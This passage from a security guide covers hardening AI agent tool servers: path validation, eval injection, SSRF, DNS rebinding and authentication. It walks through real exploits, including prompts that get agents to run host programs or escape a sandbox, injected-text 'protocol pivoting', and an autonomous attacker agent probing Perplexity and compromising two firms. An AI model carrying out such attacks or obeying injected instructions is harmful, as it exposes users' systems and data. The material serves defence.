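Suppose a tool may read only files in `/srv/docs`. A developer might check whether the requested path starts with that text. That check accepts every request in the table below, although only the first file is in the permitted folder.

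| Requested path | Real path | Starts with `/srv/docs`? | Inside the folder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/srv/docs/install.md` | `/srv/docs/install.md` | Yes | Yes |
| `/srv/docs/../secrets.txt` | `/srv/secrets.txt` | Yes | No |
| `/srv/docs-private/salaries.md` | `/srv/docs-private/salaries.md` | Yes | No |
| `/srv/docs/latest.md` (a link) | `/home/anna/keys.txt` | Yes | No |

Running the same test on the real path would catch the dots and the link but would still accept `/srv/docs-private`. Adding a slash to the end of the permitted text would exclude that folder but, on its own, would miss the dots and the link. The tool has to find the real path, then compare it with the permitted folder one component at a time.

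```python
from pathlib import Path

ROOT = Path("/srv/docs").resolve(strict=True)

def permitted_file(requested):
    real = (ROOT / requested).resolve(strict=True)
    if not real.is_relative_to(ROOT):
        raise PermissionError("file not available")
    return real
```

`resolve` follows `..` segments and symbolic links, and `is_relative_to` compares whole folder names, so `docs-private` doesn't match `docs`. The tool should open the path this function returns, because the caller's original text may still contain a link. As with customers' orders, the tool should return the same message for a missing file as for a forbidden one.

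Anthropic's filesystem server had two flaws of this kind in 2025. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's article for the security-testing company Cymulate, attributes the first, CVE-2025-53110, to a plain text-prefix test. If the user had shared a folder called `allow_dir`, the server also gave access to a neighbouring folder called `allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`. An attacker could exploit the flaw with a request in the chat and no special software, but only if a folder with a suitable name existed.

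The second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, is more instructive because the server did look for links. The logic was roughly as follows.

```text
try:
    find the real path of the requested file
    if the real path is outside the permitted folders, raise an error
    return the real path
if any error occurs:
    find the real path of the folder that contains the requested file
    if that folder is permitted, return the requested path
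```

The second half was meant for new files, which have no real path yet. But it ran after every error, including the one the server raised when it found a forbidden link. The server then checked the folder containing the link, accepted it, and returned the link's own path. Any later read or write followed the link to the forbidden file.

Beber used the first flaw to set up the second. A user with few privileges created a neighbouring folder with a matching name and put a link in it to `/etc/sudoers`, the file that controls who can act as administrator. When Anthropic's Claude read the link for a privileged user, the server returned the file. Beber also used a link to write a file that macOS runs at login, which opened the Calculator in the demonstration.

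In this demonstration, the attacker already had an account on the machine and created the link directly. The server functions that Beber lists can read, write and list files and create folders, but cannot create links, so prompt injection alone would probably not have been enough to exploit the second flaw. A link could also arrive in a code repository that the user downloads into the shared folder.

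During the tests, Claude accessed a folder outside its permitted list. It noticed this and commented that it might be a security vulnerability, but too late to prevent the access.

Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged them on 1 May and released a fix on 1 July. Beber lists versions before 0.6.3 as affected, but OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) recommends 0.6.4. Both sources give 2025.7.1 as a fixed version, so users should install that or a later one.

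When a tool writes a new file, the path it receives may be a link to a file that doesn't exist yet. Looking up the link's real path may then produce the same "not found" error as an ordinary new file, so even a tool that handles errors correctly can create the file at the link's destination. To prevent this, the tool can accept only a file name without slashes, place it in a folder that it has already checked, and open the file in a mode that only creates new files. In Python this is mode `"x"`, which fails if anything with that name exists, including a link.

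After the check but before the tool opens the file, another program with write access to the folder could replace the file with a link. On Linux, the `openat2` system call can guard against this by making the operating system refuse any path that leaves a given folder. If no untrusted program can write to the folder, the simpler check is usually enough.

### Interpreters

A tool should never run a model-supplied value as program code unless running code is its purpose. vLLM's parser broke this rule with a single call to `eval()`. Microsoft found a less obvious case in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents.

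Microsoft's researchers demonstrated the flaw, CVE-2026-26030, with an agent they built to find hotels. Its search tool took a city as an argument. To select records, the framework wrote a small Python function as text, inserted the city between quotation marks, and ran the result with `eval()`. A value containing a quotation mark could end the string early and add code. The simplified version below shows the difference between this approach and an ordinary comparison.

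```python
# Unsafe: the city becomes part of a program
matches = eval(f"lambda hotel: hotel.city == '{city}'")

# Safe: the city remains a value
def matches(hotel):
    return hotel.city == city
```

The framework's developers had expected someone to try this. Before the framework ran the text, a validator parsed it into a syntax tree. The validator required the whole text to be a single lambda, Python's short form of a function, and rejected text containing any of a list of dangerous names, such as `eval` and `open`. The framework also ran the code without access to Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers still used a single prompt to get the agent to start a program on its host machine.

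They trace the failure to several gaps:

- The list omitted several names that the attack used, including the function that passes a command to the shell.
- The test for a lambda looked only at the outermost layer, and a lambda can contain harmful code.
- Removing the built-in functions made no difference, because the attack began with an ordinary value and worked through Python's system of types to a component that loads other modules.
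- The validator examined names written in the usual way but not the same names in square brackets. The attack didn't need this gap, but another one could have used it.

Adding the missing names would have stopped this attack. But Python lets programs inspect and reach most of their own parts while they run, so attackers have many other routes, and a new version of the language or a library can create more.

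Microsoft's fix, in version 1.39.4 of the Python package, mostly replaced the blocklist with an allowlist. The validator now accepts only certain kinds of expression, such as comparisons and simple arithmetic, and only approved function calls. The only free-standing name it permits is the lambda's own parameter. It still uses a blocklist for attributes that lead into Python's type system. This is much stronger, but the framework's developers still have to write a correct allowlist for a small language, while the ordinary comparison above needs no validator.

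An agent built with Semantic Kernel was vulnerable to this flaw only if an attacker could influence its input and the agent used the framework's in-memory store for search with the default settings.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, involved a Semantic Kernel plugin that runs Python code in a cloud sandbox. Helper functions on the host machine move files in and out of that sandbox. In the version for .NET, Microsoft's software platform, a developer had accidentally marked the download helper as a tool, so the framework exposed it to the model with all its arguments. These included the path where the host should save the file, which the helper didn't check.

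An attacker could escape the sandbox with two calls. The first created a harmful script inside the sandbox, which the plugin allowed. The second downloaded the script into the folder of programs that Windows starts when the user signs in. The attack used a function that ran outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's isolation never failed.

Microsoft removed the marking in version 1.71.0, so the model can no longer call the function. Developers can still call it from their own code, but Microsoft added a check that resolves the path and compares it with a list of permitted folders. The upload helper in both the Python and .NET versions could copy any of the host's files, including encryption keys, into the sandbox. The new protection for uploads is off unless developers turn it on.

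Path validation would have limited this flaw, but a developer could also have caught it by comparing the tools the framework advertised with those in the inventory. An automated test can make that comparison before every release and stop the release if it finds an unexpected tool.

### Choosing between a blocklist, an allowlist and no interpreter

The cases above show what each approach requires of the developer.

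| Approach | What the developer has to get right | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Every dangerous form of the value, including forms that future software may introduce | Continual updates; refuses some innocent values |
| Allowlist | A definition of acceptable values with no loose parts | Somebody has to maintain it; refuses valid but unforeseen values |
| No interpreter | Ordinary code that does the one job the tool needs | More work at the start; callers lose flexibility |

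Blocklists are insecure and awkward for users, although a developer can add one to an existing tool in minutes without changing anything else. If the hotel agent had banned quotation marks and apostrophes, nobody could have searched for a hotel in L'Aquila. Blocklists are more useful for raising an alarm, since a semicolon in a package name deserves investigation even if the tool handles it safely.

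An allowlist's security depends on how much it allows. A list of 40 package names leaves almost no room for error, but users must wait for someone to approve any other package. A pattern for names accepts new packages immediately, but a mistake in one part of it can undo the protection, as happened in AgentCore.

Removing the interpreter is most limiting when callers depend on its features. A tool that starts `grep` directly can't combine it with other programs the way a shell can, and a search tool with fixed comparisons can't run a filter the developer didn't foresee. These limits are reasonable for most tools, which need only a few operations. A tool without an interpreter still needs the ownership checks described earlier.

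Whichever approach a developer chooses, the tool has to use exactly the value it checked. Doris's validator checked only part of a query, but the database received all of it. Anthropic's server checked a link's destination but returned the link itself. A good habit is to convert the argument to its final form, check that form, and pass it on unchanged.

If a developer can't avoid a command string, for instance because another company's service accepts nothing else, the best option is to choose the argument from a fixed list. If that is impractical, the developer can check the argument against a strict pattern and quote it with the language's standard library function, which is more reliable than one written by hand. These checks can't protect tools that exist to run arbitrary code, whose safety depends on the sandbox around them.

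## Checking where a tool may connect

A tool can handle a web address correctly as text and still connect to the wrong machine. `fetch_page` passes its `url` directly to an HTTP library, with no shell or database to misinterpret it, so the precautions against injection don't help. The danger depends on where the address leads, which the text of a URL doesn't determine, because the owner of a domain chooses which IP address its name points to and can change it at any time.

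Suppose the documentation assistant has to read forum threads on any public site. `fetch_page` must then accept addresses that nobody has reviewed, and the tool server has to decide whether to allow each one before it connects.

### A procedure for tools that accept addresses

Syed Anas Mohiuddin's *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (2026), the Internet-Draft mentioned earlier, tells servers to check the resolved IP address when they connect and again for every redirect. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* gives similar advice. The steps below combine this advice with ordinary precautions for web clients.

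1. Parse the address once, with the library that will make the connection, and take the scheme, host and port from the result. Libraries disagree about unusual addresses. In `https://docs.example.com@other.example/`, for example, the host is `other.example`, and the text before the @ sign is a user name. A check that finds the host by its own method may approve one machine while the library contacts another.

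2. Accept only the schemes and ports that the tool needs, which for public web pages usually means `https` on port 443. Some schemes don't use the network at all. MarkItDown's server also accepted `file://` addresses, according to Bishop Fox, and these lead to files on the server's own disk, so an IP check would have had nothing to examine. Many databases and administration pages listen on ports other than 443, so the port limit protects them even if a later step fails.

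3. Look up the host name and collect every IP address that it returns. A list of forbidden names is not enough, because an attacker can register a new domain and point it at an internal machine. The lookup also converts odd spellings to a standard form. Some libraries accept an IPv4 address written as one large number, which a text search for `127.0.0.1` would miss.

4. Refuse the request if any of those addresses is private, loopback, link-local or otherwise reserved, in IPv4 or IPv6. These ranges contain the services that trust callers because of their location. Many machines have addresses of both types, so a check that covers only IPv4 can leave the same service open through IPv6.

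5. Connect to the very IP address that passed the check, without a second lookup. The name may point somewhere else by then. The tool still needs the original host name to verify the site's certificate and to tell the web server which site it wants.

6. Turn off automatic redirects and put each new address through all the steps above. A redirect is a reply that sends the client to another address, so a harmless public page can lead to an internal one. Bishop Fox describes a flaw of this type in the agent software OpenClaw, which followed unchecked redirects when it downloaded plugins. Many ordinary sites redirect visitors, so a page-fetching tool may have to allow a few redirects, but it should stop after three or so.

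7. Limit the size of the response and the total time. A hostile site can send data without end, or one byte at a time, and occupy the server in either case. The size limit should apply after decompression, because a small compressed file can expand to many gigabytes. In many HTTP libraries the timeout covers only each wait for data, so the tool needs a separate deadline for the whole fetch, including redirects.

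The main ranges to refuse are below. The number after the slash is how many leading bits all addresses in the range share.

| Kind of address | IPv4 | IPv6 | What a connection could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback | 127.0.0.0/8 | ::1 | Services on the tool server's own machine |
| Private | 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16 | fc00::/7 | Other machines on the internal network |
| Link-local | 169.254.0.0/16 | fe80::/10 | The metadata service; machines on the same network segment |
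| Unspecified | 0.0.0.0/8 | :: | Often the tool server's own machine |
| IPv4 inside IPv6 | – | ::ffff:0:0/96, 64:ff9b::/96 | Whatever the inner IPv4 address leads to |

This list is incomplete, and a developer who copies it by hand will probably miss a range. A maintained library that checks whether an address is public is safer. The Python sketch below uses one and covers the lookup, the range check and the connection, the steps that developers most easily separate by mistake.

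```python
import http.client, ipaddress, socket, ssl

TLS = ssl.create_default_context()

def checked_address(host):
    answers = socket.getaddrinfo(host, 443, type=socket.SOCK_STREAM)
    addresses = [ipaddress.ip_address(a[4][0]) for a in answers]
    if any(not ip.is_global or ip.is_multicast for ip in addresses):
        raise PermissionError("page not available")
    return str(addresses[0])

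class CheckedConnection(http.client.HTTPSConnection):
    def connect(self):
        address = checked_address(self.host)
        plain = socket.create_connection((address, 443), timeout=5)
        self.sock = TLS.wrap_socket(plain, server_hostname=self.host)
```

The check runs inside `connect`, so code that uses this class can't skip it. Python's `http.client` doesn't follow redirects, so the calling code has to read the new address and start again from the parsing step.

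The sketch misses some internal addresses. Some networks use 64:ff9b::/96 to let IPv6 machines reach IPv4 sites, and `is_global` treats that whole range as public, so a server on such a network also has to extract and check the embedded IPv4 address. An internal service may also have a public IP address behind a firewall that admits the company's own machines, so the company should also refuse connections to its own public ranges.

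The procedure works only if the tool makes the connection itself. If the tool sends requests through a web proxy, the proxy usually receives the host name and does its own lookup, so the check belongs in the proxy. Browser-automation tools are harder to check because one page can make the browser load scripts, images and frames from dozens of other addresses. Checking the address in the tool call covers only the browser's first request, so these tools depend on controls at the network level. Mohiuddin cites a public bug report about Microsoft's Playwright server, which controls a browser, and notes that such servers may run with the user's browser profile. An attacker could then reach internal services with the user's logins as well as the machine's network access.

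### DNS rebinding

Suppose a tool server looks up a name, checks the result, and then gives the original URL to an HTTP library. The library looks up the name again before connecting. In DNS rebinding, the attacker makes the two lookups return different addresses. (DNS is the system that translates names into IP addresses.)

The attacker owns `forum.example` and runs its DNS server. The server marks every answer as valid for zero seconds so that other machines don't store it. The times in this example are invented.

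| Time | What happens | Where `forum.example` points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The tool server asks for the address | The attacker's public web server |
| 20 ms | The tool server checks the address and accepts it | The attacker's public web server |
| 21 ms | The HTTP library asks for the address again | The attacker changes the answer |
| 40 ms | The library receives the new answer | 10.0.3.7, the billing service |
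| 41 ms | The library connects, with no further check | 10.0.3.7, the billing service |

The checking code worked as its developer intended, but the library connected to an address the code had not checked. Anthropic's filesystem server, which checked a link's destination and then opened the link, had the same fault. Repeating the lookup just before connecting shortens the time between the check and the connection but does not eliminate it. The reliable fix is to connect to the IP address that was checked.

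Requiring HTTPS gives some extra protection. The billing service has no valid certificate for `forum.example`, so a client that verifies certificates disconnects before sending the request. The metadata service uses plain HTTP and can't complete a secure connection. The client still opens a connection, which can reveal whether a machine exists at that address.

DNS rebinding can also work in the other direction, where the tool server receives the request instead of making it. In the earlier example, a website used the victim's browser to reach a tool server on the victim's own computer. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects models to databases and web APIs, had a flaw of this type. GitLab's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026) explains that Google had added settings to restrict which sites could connect but had left in a fixed header that allowed every site. The flaw affected users of an older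 connection method. The Toolbox's outgoing requests had a separate flaw, which this fix did not address.

### A domain allowlist or open fetching

A company can also limit a tool to named domains. Compared with open fetching, this blocks more attacks but makes the tool less useful.

| Situation | Domain allowlist | Open fetching with internal ranges blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A user needs a new public site | Refused until someone adds it | Works |
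| A call contains an internal address | Refused unless listed | Refused if the range check is complete |
| Injected text tells the model to send data to an attacker's site | Refused | Works |
| The tool needs one particular internal service | Someone can list it | Needs an exception |

The third row matters most for the documentation assistant. Blocking internal address ranges stops `fetch_page` from reaching the billing service, but the model can still send a customer's conversation to an attacker's public site, as it did with the credentials in the earlier attack.

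Bishop Fox recommends an allowlist in addition to the range check, and a tool that needs only known sites should have both. A name on the list can still resolve to an internal address if somebody takes over the domain or misconfigures its DNS. If the tool needs an internal service, the developer can permit that service's exact name and address together.

The comparison has to use whole host names. A test for names that begin with `docs.example.com` would accept `docs.example.com.attacker.example`, which belongs to someone else. Broad entries are risky too, because an attacker can get a permitted address on an allowed domain that hosts pages for anyone who signs up.

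If a tool has to read the open web, the developer should check the IP address ranges it connects to and keep private data out of any conversation in which the model can fetch arbitrary pages.

### Google's MCP Toolbox and the missing redirect check

A tool with a fixed host can still connect to other hosts. The outgoing-request flaw in Google's Toolbox was in its general component for calling web APIs. The tool's developer configures the API, and the model may supply part of the path. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) notes that the Toolbox did some basic cleaning of these values, but its HTTP client had no policy on redirects and didn't check the target's IP address.

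Many websites have an open redirect, a page that forwards visitors to whatever address appears in the link. If the configured API had one, an attacker could supply a path to that page. The API would then redirect the Toolbox to an internal address, and the Toolbox would follow. OSV also describes a more direct variant in which the crafted path changes the request's destination.

The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and has a severity of 8.0 out of 10. According to Stanciuc, Google added protection against DNS rebinding and two lists of IP ranges, one permitted and one forbidden. The list of permitted ranges is useful because companies install a product like this to reach their own internal systems. A fixed ban on private addresses would stop many of them from using it, and they might turn off the whole check.

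An allowlist that checked only the configured host would not have helped, because it would have allowed the first request without checking the redirect.

### mcp-atlassian and a destination outside the schema

The server mcp-atlassian connects models to Jira and Confluence, Atlassian's software for tracking work and sharing documents. It had more than 4 million downloads when researchers disclosed the vulnerability CVE-2026-27826 in February 2026. According to Bishop Fox, the server took the addresses of the Jira and Confluence sites from two headers of the incoming HTTP request without validating either. Anyone who could send it a request could therefore choose where it connected.

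A developer could have validated every argument of every tool and still missed the flaw, because the headers weren't tool arguments. They didn't appear in a schema, the model never wrote them, and the code that read them ran before any tool did. *Breaking the Control Plane*, the outline of a TROOPERS conference talk by the researchers who found the flaw, makes the same point about security reviews that look only at the tools' own code.

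By default, the server accepted connections from the whole local network and required no login. The researchers combined the flaw with a path traversal flaw, CVE-2026-27825, in the tool that downloads Confluence attachments. They could direct the server to a machine they controlled, then have it save a file where the developer's computer would run it the next time someone opened a terminal, giving them control of the computer.

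Version 0.17.0 fixed the address flaw with a domain allowlist. Blocking internal address ranges instead would still have let an attacker use a machine with a public address, and it would have blocked access to Jira for companies that run it on their own network. A server that serves only one Atlassian site can go further and read the site's address from its own configuration instead of accepting it from callers.

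### Addresses that a client follows during login

Applications that connect to MCP servers fetch addresses too. When a remote server requires OAuth, it refuses the client's first request and replies with a header containing the address of its login information. Belt shows in *MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery* that the official Python and TypeScript SDKs for MCP fetched that address without checking it. A malicious server could put an internal address in the header, and the client would send a request there from the user's machine.

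To demonstrate this, Belt ran a malicious server on one port and a recording server on another. The test client was given only the address of the malicious server, but it also sent a request to the recording server. The attack needs no tool call or model output. The user only has to add the malicious server to an application and let the application connect to it.

The attacker normally can't read the reply, so this is blind SSRF. Belt says that detailed logging could write credentials from a metadata service into the client's logs. That could happen if the client runs in the cloud, but a user's laptop usually has no metadata service. An attacker is more likely to target programs listening on the laptop or services on the office network.

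According to Belt, the specification already required the login details to be on the same server. The software kits had a function that compared the details with the server's address, but it ran on the response, after the client had sent the request. Belt reported the flaw to Anthropic, which closed the report as a duplicate of one it was already tracking. The article is undated and no patch was public when Belt published it, so developers should check whether their own version still has the flaw.

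Belt proposes comparing the URL's scheme, host and port with those of the MCP server before fetching anything. Where it applies, this is better than a range check because the client knows in advance which server is right. But Belt overstates the protection in claiming that it "blocks every variant of this attack". The login details also name the server that issues access tokens, which the client contacts next. A malicious server can host valid-looking details at its own address and list an internal machine as the token server. Belt demonstrates this second request, but the proposed comparison doesn't cover it.

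The token-issuing server often legitimately belongs to another company, so a client can't require it to have the same host. The client should instead run the full procedure on the server's address. Belt warns that an attacker can get past a range check with DNS rebinding, but this works only if the client does a second lookup instead of connecting to the address it checked. Companies with an internal login service will need an exception for it, which an administrator should set in the client's configuration.

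### Whether the flaw is structural

Mohiuddin argued in May 2026 that SSRF in MCP servers results from how people build these servers, not from one team's carelessness. He predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. In October he reported that five organizations had since fixed it: Google, JPMorgan, Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that this was when his argument "stopped being a guess". He also says that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have open findings.

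The five organisations seem to have made the mistake independently. JPMorgan copied its code from AWS, but the AWS version didn't have the flaw. Developers using MCP also have many chances to make the mistake, because fetching pages and calling APIs are among the most common things people want a model to do.

However, this prediction was a weak test of the argument, because SSRF was common in web applications long before MCP and would be expected in unrelated servers even if the protocol made no difference. Mohiuddin was looking for the flaw, and the published account doesn't say how many servers he examined without finding it. The earlier surveys suggest that it affects a small minority of public servers. The share would be higher among servers that accept addresses, since many tools never do, but nobody has compared it with the share among ordinary web applications that accept addresses.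 That comparison would test the argument much better than more examples would.

Mohiuddin's draft attributes the pattern to a lack of binding security requirements in the MCP specification. That claim is too strong, because the specification does require servers to validate tool inputs, though only in the general terms quoted earlier.

The dispute over names concerns a broader idea in the same draft, "protocol pivoting". An attacker plants an instruction in text that one agent reads. That agent then calls an internal tool, or passes the instruction as a normal task to a second agent, which trusts it because it came from another agent. Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers this essentially prompt injection, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* ("AI agents can pass malicious commands to one another through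 MCP"). Bishop Fox makes a similar point about SSRF in MCP servers, calling it an old web vulnerability "in new packaging", though it doesn't discuss Mohiuddin's argument.

Vervier's objection is convincing about the attack's origin, since the attack begins with injected text and ends with SSRF, and both already had names. The new term is still useful to describe how an instruction gains trust as one agent passes it to another. A developer of a single tool can ignore the dispute, because the server has to check the destination no matter which agent chose it.

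If teams keep making this mistake independently, the maintainers of the official software kits could prevent much of it by including a fetch function that performs all the checks. Developers would then need extra effort to make an unsafe request. The OAuth flaw in those same kits suggests that the maintainers need such a function too.

### An attack that the checks blocked

In late 2026 an attacker spent about two weeks using an autonomous AI agent to look for cloud credentials at Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. The attacker wanted access to AI models on Amazon Bedrock. Perplexity published an account of the incident on 2 December.

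The agent created disposable accounts in late October and explored slowly at first. On 2 November it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, roughly 62 a second. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* reports two more bursts the next day, of about 9,300 and 12,700 requests. When Perplexity limited an account's requests, the agent switched to another. It used more than 40 email accounts and about 290 proxy addresses.

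Part of the campaign tested Perplexity's features for fetching links. The agent tried to make them contact cloud metadata services, using disguised addresses, DNS rebinding domains and chains of redirects. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Attacker Bombards Perplexity with Thousands of Requests* quotes the company as saying that "outbound URL validation and authorization checks blocked every probe".

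This account comes only from Perplexity, which has an interest in reporting that its defences held, and the news reports cite no independent investigation. Perplexity found files, including the agent's notes, on a server that the attacker had left exposed. These could in principle support its account, but some were incomplete, and Perplexity warned that agents can misread responses and overstate their success.

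The number of requests is also a poor measure of how thoroughly the agent tested the address checks. NDTV Profit's *'13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests'* (2026) reports that the agent tried about 28,000 guessed API routes on 2 November, so much of the traffic was probably unrelated to fetching links. The reports don't give the number of rebinding or redirect attempts. They also don't describe how Perplexity's validation works, so readers can't tell which steps of the procedure above it uses.

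The account is still useful evidence that a well-built check can withstand an attacker who tries many variants. An agent can revisit its failures far more patiently than most people would. In the recovered files, Perplexity counted 37 conclusions that a line of attack was a dead end, and later tasks tried something new based on 19 of them. A filter that misses one unusual spelling of an address might survive a few attempts by hand, but it would be much less likely to survive an agent this persistent.

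According to NDTV Profit, Perplexity nevertheless blocked the DNS services that the attacker had used and strengthened its network restrictions afterwards. Blocking those services will stop a repeat of the same attack, although another attacker can easily run a different one.

The agent got further at two other companies. Perplexity identified both from the exposed files and warned them. At one, the agent found a working access token that someone had deleted from the code but not from its history. At the other, it logged in to an exposed management service in a demonstration system and installed a program that ran the agent's commands for 15 hours, collecting passwords and cloud credentials. Going by Help Net Security's description, the agent did not have to get past an address check in either case.

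## Credentials, permissions and approval for each call

A tool call can have well-formed arguments and a permitted destination even though the caller has no right to make it. For example, a request for invoice 20417 should succeed only if it comes from the customer who owes the money, because answering anyone else would leak data. The tool server therefore has to know who is calling and use only that person's permissions. The application can then apply further rules, and for a few calls it should ask a person for approval.

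### Authenticating every caller

Authentication establishes who sent a request, and authorization decides what that caller may do. A server that skips authentication can't authorize callers, because it doesn't know who they are. About 40% of the live MCP servers in the largest survey described earlier required no credentials.

The MCP server for Apache Pinot accepted any query beginning with `SELECT`. By default, it also listened on every network interface and required no login, according to *CVE-2026-49257 Detail* (2026) in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49257*, any machine that could reach port 8080 could call 14 tools, including ones that create schemas and change table settings. The server passed every call to the database with its own stored token or password, so any caller had the full privileges of the server's account. The exposed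 tools help explain how an attacker could control the database even though the query check was supposed to allow only reading.

The published version numbers could mislead an operator. Akamai lists versions up to 1.1.0 as affected, whereas NVD lists versions up to 3.0.1 and gives 3.1.0 as the fix. They probably differ because StarTree left its new OAuth option off by default, and it was still off in 3.0.1. Someone who upgraded to a version between 1.1.0 and 3.1.0 and kept the default settings would still have had an open server. A safer server would not listen on the network until the operator had configured a login.

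In October 2026, IBM disclosed two flaws in Langflow, its low-code program for building agents and workflows. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, explains how they combine. An auto-login feature, on by default, answered an unauthenticated request with a full administrator session. An attacker could use that session to list Langflow's MCP tools, create a workflow containing Python code, and have the server run it. According to *Langflow* (Cornelißen, 2026), both flaws score 9.8 out of 10 and affect versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Only version 1.13.0 fixes them.

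IBM had already tried to fix auto-login. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on token issuance describes the earlier flaw, which let anyone who could reach the server get an administrator token valid for 365 days. Trent says that the first fixes shortened the token's lifetime but still let anonymous callers get one. A shorter lifetime does little good if an attacker can request another token.

Another fix was incomplete because one function left `none`, the default, out of its list of authentication modes that needed an API key, according to IBM's *Security Bulletin* of August 2026. As a result, Langflow treated callers without credentials as the administrator when an optional component was running. Code should give no permissions to a caller it can't identify.

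As of 3 November, Cornelißen knew of no attacks using the October flaws, but a public module for Metasploit, a toolkit for testing exploits, could already bypass the login and list the tools. Trent notes that criminals had used an older Langflow flaw that required no authentication in ransomware campaigns. Operators whose server was open to the internet should therefore upgrade and replace the API keys stored on it. They need to set up password logins before upgrading, because version 1.13.0 turns off auto-login and may lock them out.

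### Services on the same machine

Developers often omit the login on a server that accepts connections only from its own machine. An attack that Microsoft calls AutoJack shows why this is unsafe if an agent on that machine can browse the web. Its target was AutoGen Studio, a prototype interface for building agents, which had three weaknesses:

- It checked that a connection's `Origin` header named the local machine, but not which program was connecting.
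- Its login code skipped every address under `/api/mcp`, because the developers expected the code behind those addresses to do its own check. That code had no check, so turning on a login in the settings made no difference there.
- It read the command for starting a new MCP server from the connection's URL and ran it without consulting a list of permitted programs.

In the demonstration, a user asked a browsing agent to summarise a web page. A script on the page connected to AutoGen Studio, which then opened the Calculator under the developer's account. A real attacker could have started any other program.

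On the first weakness, Microsoft argues that whatever the agent loads takes on the machine's local identity, but doesn't explain how the `Origin` header comes to match. A browser normally sets `Origin` to the site that served the page, so a page from a remote site should fail the check. An agent that can run its own code doesn't face this obstacle, because the code can put any value in the header. `Origin` is useful against ordinary websites, but it doesn't prove which program is calling.

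The vulnerable code never appeared in a release on PyPI, so the flaw affected only developers who built AutoGen Studio from its development branch. The fixed version keeps the start command on the server and gives the connection only an identifier for it. The login code now covers the MCP addresses too.

A local tool server that uses stdio doesn't need a separate login, but one that listens on a port should require a random secret, which the host can generate when it starts the server. A browsing agent that runs under the same user account and can read files may find that secret. Microsoft therefore advises giving the agent its own user account, container or virtual machine.

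A rule that restricts a function to local callers can also fail because of a bug. AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* lists a flaw that let attackers bypass Langflow's "localhost-only" rule and add MCP server configurations.

### How MCP's authorization rules changed

The protocol gained its authorization rules in stages, so a server that followed an older version may lack checks that the current one requires.

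| Version | Change | What it means for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Clients and remote servers have a standard way to log users in |
| June 2025 | Servers become OAuth resource servers; clients must name the server they want a token for | A separate login service can issue tokens that work at one server only |
| November 2025 | Incremental consent to permissions | An application can ask for an extra permission when it first needs it |
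| July 2026 | Dynamic Client Registration deprecated | New client programs identify themselves through a published document |

The first row comes from AI Large Model Application Practice's *What's New in MCP 2025*, and the next two from the change lists for June and November 2025. WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that many published guides do not yet reflect the deprecation of Dynamic Client Registration. Zhou and colleagues found their most common OAuth flaw in this automatic sign-up feature. The deprecation addresses that flaw only on servers whose developers adopt the replacement.

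Authorization is still optional in MCP, so a server that accepts calls from anyone can comply with the protocol. The specification recommends that servers using authorization tell the client which permissions, or scopes, a request needs, so that the client can ask the user for only those.

### When the model asks for another customer's invoice

Suppose the company adds a `read_invoice` tool to the documentation assistant so that logged-in customers can ask about their bills. Customer 118 is logged in, and a forum post causes the model to request invoice 20417, which belongs to customer 204. The invoice number is correctly formatted, the invoice exists, and the tool's database account can read every invoice.

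Checking that a tool's `invoice_id` and `customer_id` arguments match does not prevent unauthorized access, because an attacker can choose both values. If the model supplies invoice 20417 and customer 204, which match, the server returns the invoice.

The server should take the customer's identity from the login instead:

```python
def read_invoice(arguments, session):
    row = database.fetch_one(
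        "SELECT body FROM invoices WHERE id = %s AND customer_id = %s",
        (arguments["invoice_id"], session.customer_id),
    )
    if row is None:
        raise LookupError("invoice not available")
    return row["body"]
```

Here `session` is the application's record of who logged in, which the model can't edit. A remote MCP server would get the same information from the access token on each request. For invoice 20417, the query finds no row that belongs to customer 118, so the server refuses the call.

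Langflow had several flaws of this kind. In its August bulletin, IBM describes old addresses for running workflows that still worked but didn't check ownership as their replacements did, so any logged-in user could run another user's private workflow. Because of a separate flaw, Langflow accepted a user's identifier as proof of identity. A public page revealed the identifier, so a stranger could use it to read that user's chat history and add messages. According to *Langflow < 1.9.1*, an entry in Pentest-Tools.com's database, the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities includes another missing ownership check.

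A correct check can still fail to protect a user's data if the server then reuses something that belongs to another user. IBM describes a Langflow cache that stored connections to MCP servers under each server's display name alone. If two users had chosen the same display name for their servers, the second user's call could go through the first user's connection and return the first user's data. The cache should have stored each connection under the user's identity as well as the server's name.

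Permission to use a tool also shouldn't include permission to read its credentials. According to *IBM Langflow Oss*, stack.watch's list of vulnerabilities, a user given access to someone else's Langflow workflow could retrieve the owner's stored credentials for other services. Credentials should also have narrow permissions, so that a missed check exposes only a few records. AgentCore's default role exposed everything in the account.

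### Forwarding and exchanging tokens

Now suppose the invoices are behind a separate billing API. The tool server needs a credential for that API, and the easiest solution is to forward the token that it received from the customer's application. This is unsafe because the login service issued the token for a different recipient. The token's contents might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
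  "sub": "customer-118",
  "aud": "https://tools.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "invoices:read tickets:write",
  "exp": 1796500000
}
```

In the token, `sub` identifies the user, `scope` lists the permissions and `exp` gives the expiry time. The audience field, `aud`, names the service that should accept the token, in this case the tool server. The login service signs the token, so nobody can change the audience without invalidating the signature. According to WorkOS, each service must compare the audience with its own address and reject the token if they differ.

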